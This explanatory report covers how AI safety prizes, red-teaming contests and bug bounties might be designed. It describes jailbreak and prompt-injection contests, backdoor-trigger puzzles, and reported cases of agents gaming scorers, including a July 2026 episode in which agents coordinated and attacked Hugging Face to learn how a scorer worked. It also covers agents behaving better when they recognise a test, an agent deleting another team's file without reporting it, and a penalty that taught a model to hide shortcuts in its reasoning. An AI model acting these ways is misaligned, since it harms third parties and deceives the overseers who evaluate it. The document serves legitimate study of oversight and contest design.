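Nobody has to define success in advance under this scheme. A fashionable result that wins in the first year may look worthless by the fifth. Entrants would struggle to tailor their work to the judges, because the organiser would not yet have chosen them. Later juries would also have evidence that isn't available before a contest's deadline, such as whether a method worked on more capable systems.

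The delay makes the prize less attractive to researchers. If a researcher values money 10 percent less for each year of waiting, the $100 million available for one year's contributions is worth about $59 million to them when they do the work. Someone without savings would still need a grant. Juries may also reward work whose benefits are easy to see and overlook a precaution that prevented an accident, because they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

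The reader of Delaney's post thought the scheme's success would depend on its choice of jurors, who would have to explain which outcomes they would reward. Researchers could also infer this from the reputations or published views of well-known jurors. But the better researchers can predict a jury's preferences, the more easily they can write to please it. If they can't predict them at all, the prize gives them little reason to choose one project over another.

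### Whether AI can do the judging

Delaney says paying later might also save experts' time, because advanced AI could do the judging by then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can now do one part of that job, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

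The human figure applies only to pairs of proposals where one was clearly preferred. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each one from 1 to 5. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their scores with their partners, and revised them. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair.

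| Judgements included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, with strong confidence | 68% |
| The 92 pairs: strong confidence and a gap of at least two points | 77% |

Discussion alone did not make researchers more likely to agree with people outside the conversation. In any prize judged by experts, the finalists are likely to be close in quality, and a different panel might well rank them differently, even after the judges have talked. An organiser could give equal prizes to finalists that the judges cannot confidently rank.

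A reader of *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One author replied that capable models should gain more from extra reasoning time than from a staged discussion, but accepted that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A contest judge with a day might do much better, as might a model that could search the literature.

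A model can do well at other work and still judge proposals poorly. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

A co-author of *TASTE*, replying to another reader, expected models to improve faster at judging research when an experiment can settle the question, because tests with clear measurements are easier to build and to train on. The co-author was unsure how far the skill would carry over to ideas that nobody can check by experiment, which are the ideas that a prize judged by experts has to compare.

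A larger set of proposals would reduce the noise in a test like TASTE but would not show whether the experts were right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with scores from conference reviewers. A model that matches such labels perfectly has learned to predict the reviewers' judgments, including their mistakes.

AI judges would also be easy to game. An entrant can run the same commercial model, revise a proposal hundreds of times and submit the version that scores highest, much as a Kaggle entrant can tune to a public leaderboard. Baig and colleagues found biases that would help such an entrant. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, so an entrant might gain by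 repeating the organiser's wording. Taking a vote among many copies of one model would not remove these biases, because every copy shares them.

For now, AI would be more useful as an assistant to human judges. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and traced 17 percent of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9 percent to someone not knowing about earlier work. A model could point out both kinds of mistake before the judges vote. Another 44 percent came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what matters, and a prize organiser still needs people to settle those.

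## Prizes for finding faults in AI models

Finding faults in an AI model is easier to reward than proposing a research idea, because an entrant can prove a fault by making the model fail, while judges have to guess whether an idea would work. Attacking a system to find its faults is called red teaming, and a red-teaming contest gives prizes for it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults. In DARPA's contest, entrants proved a flaw with an input that crashed the program. For an AI model, the proof is usually a record of a chatbot giving a forbidden answer or an agent taking a forbidden action.

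Awarding a prize for a safe system is harder, because no number of failed attacks proves that it is safe. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest that rewarded both attack and defence. Some teams wrote defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, and others tried to extract it. The best attack extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts, and the best defence was broken by the fewest attackers. An extracted secret proves that an attack worked, but a defender's score depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. The organisers also had to check that each defence left the chatbot useful, and they accepted only 44 of the 72 submitted.

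### Three contests compared

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its chatbot Claude protected by classifiers, which are filters trained to block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that entrants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on every question. Four entrants got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

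The security company Gray Swan runs repeated contests on a website called the Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with $40,000 in prizes. Each entrant controlled some text, such as an email, that an AI agent would read during a task, and had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each of the 13 models. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios scheduled each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

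In early 2026, Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel opened a $50,000 puzzle with three very large models and a small practice model, all with hidden triggers. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the practice model's trigger. Three entrants fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two.

| | Anthropic | Gray Swan's Arena | Jane Street and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Detailed answers to eight forbidden questions | A harmful action that the agent's reply conceals | Finding the planted trigger and its effect |
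| Judge | An AI grader, with Anthropic deciding what was universal | Automatic checks and an AI judge | Organisers who knew the answer |
| Prize money | $55,000 paid | $40,000, then $300,000 after the relaunch | $50,000 offered |
| Disclosure | Winners' names and broad types of strategy | Full data to two government institutes, part of it to AI companies and a little to the public | The practice trigger and one of the other three |

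Even when a failure is visible, a judge has to decide whether it counts. Anthropic's grader, a copy of Claude, refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent on one question. In an Arena contest in 2025, entrants could appeal against the AI judges' decisions to experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes. Failures may also be hard to repeat. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work a second time. An organiser should therefore say in advance how often an attack has to succeed.

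Publishing an attack can help other attackers, so Gray Swan limited what it released. It gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open ones, but published only 95 attacks, all against one open model. None of the 95 worked on any closed model. Jane Street can reuse its unsolved triggers, which gave it a different reason to keep them secret.

### Paying per finding, by first finder or by severity

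The rules of Gray Swan's 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set out several ways to pay participants. One was a $15,000 pool for the first two weeks, divided equally among all successful attacks. In the company's example, 3,000 successful attacks would earn $5 each.

A competition that pays the same amount for every fault favours shallow ones. Suppose an entrant has 100 hours, and a shallow fault takes two hours to find while a deep one takes 50. The entrant can report 50 shallow faults or two deep ones, so a deep fault is only worth looking for if its prize is at least 25 times as large.

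Paying per finding can also reward one discovery many times. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. At $5 each, they would have earned $315 for arguably a single idea. Gray Swan's 2025 rules gave no extra credit for making the same model fail at the same task twice, but entrants could still reuse an attack on other models and tasks. Some repetition is useful because it shows how widespread a weakness is.

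Paying only the first finder removes the reward for repeating a known fault but encourages secrecy and haste. Gray Swan offered $300 to the first person to make a given model fail at every task released that week. An entrant who has made the model fail at eight of nine tasks has good reason to tell nobody, since a rival could use the information to finish first. The rules also banned sharing attacks until 30 days after the contest, which kept successful attacks from people who might misuse them but prevented entrants from building on one another's work.

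An organiser can avoid a race to find each fault first by splitting the prize. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest with four faults planted in an image-recognition model and $1,000 for each, shared by everyone who identified it. Five entries identified at least one. Late finders still earned something, and several independent discoveries of the same fault gave the organiser more evidence than one would. But entrants had no reason to help each other, because each additional finder reduced the others' share.

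A third method is to pay by severity, as Google does in its bug bounties for ordinary software. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Google roughly tripled its highest rewards in July 2024. Google received more high-value bugs. Experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers did not rise, but a few were highly productive. The total number of bugs rose by about 37 percent, but the evidence that the higher rewards caused this increase is weaker. The results suggest that a bigger prize attracts better work if the increase goes to the most serious faults.

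Someone has to judge how severe a fault is, and at Google the judges work for the company that pays the prize. A low rating saves the company money and makes its product look safer, so an outside panel should at least hear appeals. AI faults are also harder to rate than many software bugs. A reviewer can see which records a faulty database exposed, but the harm from a partial answer about a weapon depends on what the reader already knows. Microsoft used a simpler rule in a prompt-injection contest and gave more points for harder levels. This avoids judging harm, but a fault that is hard to find may not be serious.

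Anthropic paid only for complete success. In an earlier bounty it had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of them would also have revealed worrying gaps. For the $10,000 prize in the public test, Anthropic no longer required a single strategy but still required answers to all eight questions. An organiser could pay a small amount for each new question answered and much more for a universal jailbreak.

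Gray Swan's 2025 rules also set aside $10,000 for entrants who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, which counts against a model that refuses everything.

### Planted faults and false alarms

Planting a fault gives the organiser a known answer to check each entry against. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) shows why this matters. After six weeks and thousands of tests, Kruger announced in March that he had found the triggers for all three large models. Each one reliably made a model do something it normally refused to do, and another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the puzzle. When Jane Street published its answers in May, all three of his were wrong, but a judge without those answers might well have given him the prize. He concluded that he had mistaken the models' ordinary willingness to play a role for planted behaviour.

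Kruger had also looked for clues in the published interests of the people who built the puzzle. This led him to a wrong answer, but any planted fault carries some risk that entrants will study the organiser instead of the model. DARPA banned a similar tactic, in which entrants guessed which code its organisers had written.

Even a planted fault may not behave as its makers intended. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that the practice trigger was meant to be the first 15 digits of pi but often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant, saladino93, found so many prompts with the same effect that he doubted he had found the real trigger. An organiser should test how wide a range of prompts sets off the fault before deciding which answers to accept.

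A fixed answer also means that finding other faults earns nothing. tushard found that some harmless wording made one of the models write a less secure password check. That could matter to a programmer who relied on the model, but it wasn't the planted fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes having no principled way to tell planted faults from quirks of the model or side effects of the investigation. Investigators face the same difficulty outside puzzles, where they have no answer key to check their findings against.

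Methods that find planted faults may not find faults that arise in ordinary training. saladino93 solved the first large model by comparing its parameters with those of the original model, which showed exactly what the organisers had changed. A fault from ordinary training is mixed in with everything else the model learned, and no copy of the model exists that differs only in that fault. Solving such a puzzle is therefore better evidence that a method can detect tampering than that it can detect unintended faults.

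Decoy models and a way to check that the answer has not changed make such a prize fairer. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a company's contest with seven small models, including one with an undisclosed trigger and five decoys. Decoys show which methods raise false alarms. The company also published a cryptographic commitment, which is a code computed from the answer. The code does not reveal the answer, but anyone can use it later to check that the answer is the same.

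### What an unclaimed prize shows

Sponsors tend to treat an unclaimed prize as evidence that a system is safe. Nobody won Anthropic's earlier bounty, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic described the prototype as robust to thousands of hours of red teaming, though the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

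The public test of the improved version took about 3,700 hours and produced one universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at that rate, 3,000 hours of testing would produce none about 44 percent of the time (*e*^(−3,000/3,700)). The prototype could therefore have gone unbroken even if it was no harder to break than the improved version. The tests had different questions and rules, and one success gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but the two results differ less than the words "unbroken" and "broken" suggest. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days of the public test, so that prize would also have gone unclaimed if Anthropic had ended the test then.

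How much an unclaimed prize shows depends on how likely the entrants were to find a fault if there was one. Suppose an organiser believes at the start that there is an 80 percent chance of a serious fault. If entrants would find an existing fault with probability *q*, the chance that there is one after nobody claims the prize is

0.8(1 − *q*)/(0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2)

| Chance that entrants would find an existing fault, *q* | Chance of a fault after nobody claims the prize |
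|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

If the search was weak, an unclaimed prize is almost no evidence that a model is free of faults. ARC Prize made a similar inference about capability in 2024, when it called five months without a winner "strong evidence" that no solution existed. That December, OpenAI's o3 passed the winning threshold, though it ran outside the contest's limits.

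The size of the prize affects who takes part. If someone had won the full $15,000 in Anthropic's earlier bounty, it would have come to about $5 for each hour entrants spent. People who can earn a good salary testing software have little financial reason to enter, though some will for the challenge or the reputation. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did.

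The number of entrants is a poor measure of effort, because a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results that Dziemian and colleagues report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), which studied 35 software bounty programmes, found that each further bug is harder for the same researcher to find. An organiser therefore needs new people as well as more hours from existing entrants.

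Whether a model withstands a contest also depends on the number of attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of faults. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have a 61 percent chance of withstanding 100 of them, but less than a 1 percent chance of withstanding 1,000.

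Access to the models can matter as much as prize money. Jane Street's entrants could download the large models, but each took up about 600 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. The free online service was slow and had a daily limit, and saladino93 could not get it to work for the third model. These obstacles partly explain why nobody found the third model's trigger. Other contests restrict methods. Gray Swan's 2025 rules banned automated tools, so a model that withstood the contest might still have failed against an attacker who used them. Contests can also give entrants more access than real attackers would have. Dziemian and colleagues let entrants see the agent's whole conversation and asked companies to switch off their extra filters, so the success rates overstate what a typical attacker could achieve with one message.

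The contest's instructions also influence which faults people find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples of harm, and fewer succeeded when they explicitly defined harm. Human entrants may respond differently, but a prize has to define what it pays for, and a clear definition may narrow the search. An unclaimed prize for one kind of fault is not evidence about other kinds.

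Jane Street's puzzle is the clearest example of why an unclaimed prize doesn't show that a model is free of faults. Two of the three large models had hidden triggers that nobody found, although about 100 people had entered and the models' parameters were public. An organiser could likewise secretly plant faults of varying difficulty in a system before a red-teaming contest, to measure how thoroughly entrants search it. If entrants find nine of ten planted faults and no others, the system is probably free of similar faults that are equally easy to find. If they find only one of the ten, the lack of other discoveries is weak evidence that the system has no other faults.

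## Competitions whose entrants are AI systems that can game the test

In most of the contests described so far, a person had to find the loophole. An AI agent can find one without being asked, whether it is the entrant or is doing the work for a person. The PetFinder.my team knew it had hidden stolen answers in its program, but someone who submits an agent's work may not know how the agent got its score.

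Agents increasingly reason about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario they are in. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and saw it increase across safety tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming does no harm by itself, but a model has to do it before it can deliberately evade a check.

An agent can also produce thousands of versions of an entry with little effort. If all the versions are equally good and the test has a random error of about 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 7.7. The gain from luck alone therefore grows slowly with the number of versions. An agent gains far more if it can learn from each score, as the attacks on Kaggle's leaderboard showed.

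### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There was no prize money, and the agents were only trying to get a passing score.

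The trouble usually began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for a way to cheat and found one another. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the benchmark paper and expected the scorer to check how they got each answer and disqualify them.

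As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate or to tamper with the scoring. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and METR concludes that its main purpose was to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers.

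OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the main model involved was a research prototype it never meant to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and relied on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to read most of the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The finding about motives comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which is useful evidence but may be incomplete.

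Prize organisers should make sure that every task has a solution, as ARC Prize did by having people solve its puzzles. Keeping the answers secret is not enough, because entrants may attack the scoring system to learn what it rewards.

The disqualification rule that the agents expected stopped them from using the simple cheat, but it also gave them a reason to hide what they had done. Dropping such a rule would be worse, because the simple cheat would then pass. The rule needs to be enforced using records that entrants cannot access.

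The scoring may also have encouraged cooperation. Each agent had to meet a fixed standard, so it lost nothing by helping another agent pass. A threshold prize that pays everyone who reaches the required score has the same weakness. When a prize is awarded by rank, a human entrant would normally keep a loophole secret, but nobody knows whether copies of the same model would.

### How cheating spreads between agents

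Milder cheating is routine. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked in its hacking tests tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. In one task that was impossible because it had been misconfigured, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

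Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle whether it cheated. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often wrote no reasoning about the forbidden step. AISI therefore reads records by hand before it publishes a capability score. NIST, the American standards agency, also had people confirm each successful cheat that its AI tool detected. An organiser could check a few finalists this way, but hardly the 98,208 entries to the 2026 ARC Prize.

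Cheats can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

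Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The cheating also carried over to new problems. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen only an empty record.

These agents were teammates, and rivals may behave differently. But in an open-source contest, rivals read one another's entries too. Publishing winning code helps people expose cheating, as Minixhofer did in the PetFinder.my contest. If the next entrants are agents, an organiser who disqualifies an entry should close the loophole before publishing the entry's code.

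### What a prize for low cheating rates would reward

An organiser might try to reward honest agents directly, since agents' cheating rates are now public. Gray Swan, the company behind the Arena contests, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models tested, at 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

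If $1 million went to the model with the lowest measured cheating rate, an agent could win by refusing every task, so the prize would also have to require completed work. An agent could do nearly as well by cheating in ways the graders miss.

An agent might also win by recognising the test and behaving better during it. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts once it was told that it was in a benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but an agent may still recognise the type of scenario. A large prize would give companies a reason to build similar scenarios and train their agents on them.

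Small differences at the top of the ranking would also decide who got the money. Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4 percentage points, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are only 0.3 points apart, which a few runs in a single scenario could explain. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be luck. A cheating rate like this is better suited to excluding bad entrants than to choosing a winner.

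A single rate also doesn't show how much harm the cheating did. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An organiser would need to give that more weight than a made-up figure in a practice exercise, even though some people would call it carelessness.

Organisers can make some cheating easier to detect by planting opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added shortcuts to a set of programming tasks so that a program could detect when an agent took one. This removes the need for an AI judge or for people to read every record. The method resembles the planted faults in a red-teaming contest and has a similar weakness, because an agent that avoids the planted shortcuts may still take others.

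### Testing an AI that may behave differently later

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems may come to detect tests and change their behaviour without anyone programming them to, and uses game theory to work out what a test can show when they do.

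In their example, a company plans to run a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then use it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use. The company releases it only if no test reveals a hole.

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes a hole 1 percent of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence that the assistant is safe. People reason roughly this way when they treat a long run of successes as proof of safety.

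If the assistant always knows when it is being tested, the same clean record is no evidence that it is aligned. A misaligned assistant would then write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code in all 10,000 uses, so the chance that the assistant is misaligned stays at 50 percent after it passes.

Now suppose the tests look exactly like real use. The assistant must choose one probability, *p*, of writing a hole on any job. If it gains one point for each hole after release and nothing for secure code, its expected gain is

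(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

A higher *p* lowers the assistant's chance of passing but raises the number of holes it expects to write after release. The best balance for the assistant is *p* = 1/1,001. It then passes 37 percent of the time and writes about ten holes if it passes. A pass lowers the chance that it is misaligned from 50 to 27 percent.

Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would hardly change the 37 percent, because the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often. The benefit would come after release, when it would write about one security hole instead of ten. The incentives matter just as much. If each piece of secure code were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as a hole, its best strategy would be never to write a hole, because it would lose all 10,000 uses after a single failure.

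Perfectly realistic tests are hard to build, and small imperfections matter. Suppose one real job in 1,000 contains a sign that never appears in a test, such as a genuine customer's payment record. An AI assistant can behave well on every job without that sign, including every test, and misbehave only when it sees one.

| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Holes in 10,000 uses after passing |
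|---|---|---|
| Writes holes at a fixed rate of 1 percent | 0.004% | 100 |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Recognises one real job in 1,000 | 100% | 10 |

In the last case, adding more tests makes no difference. Doubling the size of the final test may therefore achieve nothing, whereas making the test harder to distinguish from real use could help a great deal. An organiser could do that by drawing the test from real jobs, or by continuing to insert tests into real work after the award. A single check soon after the award may not be enough, since Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that passed testing and began to reject other companies' ink only months later.

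The model also assumes that the company notices every hole. If some kinds of harm are undetectable, a misaligned assistant will choose those and never be caught. DARPA's contest had an unintentional version of this problem, in which patches passed every automatic check without fixing the flaw.

Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. Real AI systems do not calculate an ideal rate of misbehaviour, and the experiments on test awareness found shifts in both directions. The example is more useful for examining an organiser's own argument. Anyone who says an entry is safe because it passed 1,000 tests is relying on one row of the table and should be able to identify which one.

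### Penalties that hide misconduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and organisers may be tempted to deduct points when that text reveals a plan to cheat. In a small training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

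During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Anyone who judged the run by those words alone would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

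In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It was one small run and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

A safety prize that punishes visible misconduct would create the same pressure. If an entry loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the entrant can gain by training the model not to mention shortcuts, which is easier than training it not to take them. The organiser would then lose its best clue to how the entry works. It is safer to score what the agent did and keep the reasoning for investigators. Even then, disqualifying entries based on their reasoning would give entrants some incentive to hide shortcuts, so the organiser should look for other evidence before removing an entry.

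This kind of mistake is easy to make and fairly easy to detect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that affected 8 percent of training environments, and argues that reading 100 random samples of what the scorer received would probably have revealed it. If 8 percent of samples were affected, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An organiser can check its own scoring system in the same way before a competition opens.

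### When agents do the research

People can also use agents to do the research that a safety prize is meant to attract. If the organiser has a sound measure, this might bring results quickly and cheaply. But an agent that is good at raising a sound score is probably also good at raising a flawed one. Human entrants might take months to discover that a test rewards a word filter, whereas the agents in the July evaluation found a cheat for every task within hours. The organiser should therefore have agents try to game the scoring rules before announcing them.

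AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gives AI safety research as an example. A misleading write-up does little harm in a contest that runs each entry on a held-out test, but it could win a prize for research ideas, where judges may see only the write-up and cheap AI labour can supply hundreds of them. If a contest for research ideas accepts experimental claims, the organiser should ask for the code and the full record of experiments, including the failed ones, and rerun the main result before paying.

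## Paying AI companies for safe conduct

AI companies already compete for the profits and influence that go to whoever first builds a much more powerful system. A payment for safe conduct has to compete with that prize, which no safety organiser controls. Models of the race give some idea of how large the payment would have to be.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which precautions slow companies down. Each company has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The company with the highest *c* − *s* builds the system first, and the system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A company values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the company gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival, ranging from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers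 losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing just under *s* − 0.2, which is then roughly its expected payoff. Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore overtake unless

*s* ≤ 0.2/*e*

If *e* is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If *e* is 1, the chance is 80 percent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

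The pressure in this example comes from the company that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified race, where people who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The players had far less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that a safety prize should appeal to the companies in second and third place as well as the leader.

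### Three reasons to hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to race into three parts. In the model, three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When they race, they put half their computing power into making AI more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

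In the model, a month's delay reduces the cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*) (here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity). A company accepts the delay only if *H* falls by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the commercial prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

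| Reason to hurry | Formula | Size, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth more if it comes sooner | *r* | 0.25 |
| Each company counts only a third of the risk it adds | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5 |

The contest looks ten times as important as the other two reasons combined, partly because Gan set κ so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two reasons leave unexplained.

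The reasons also reinforce each other. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if companies already count all the risk they add. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

More competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

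### When companies might slow down unpaid

A disaster would also destroy the companies' own profits, so they may have a selfish reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, a disaster can happen only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety.

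Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and stay flat if they pause, and safety advances at 40 percent of racing speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers their annual profit growth by 6 percentage points, to 4 percent. If being ahead of safety carries a constant annual risk of disaster above 6 percent, both do better if they keep pace with safety than if they race forever. Either might still be tempted to pull ahead, because progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's.

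Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only possible outcome when the risk is low, and that companies cannot keep racing forever when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A modest payment could matter in this range if it paid for an inspection that both companies trusted.

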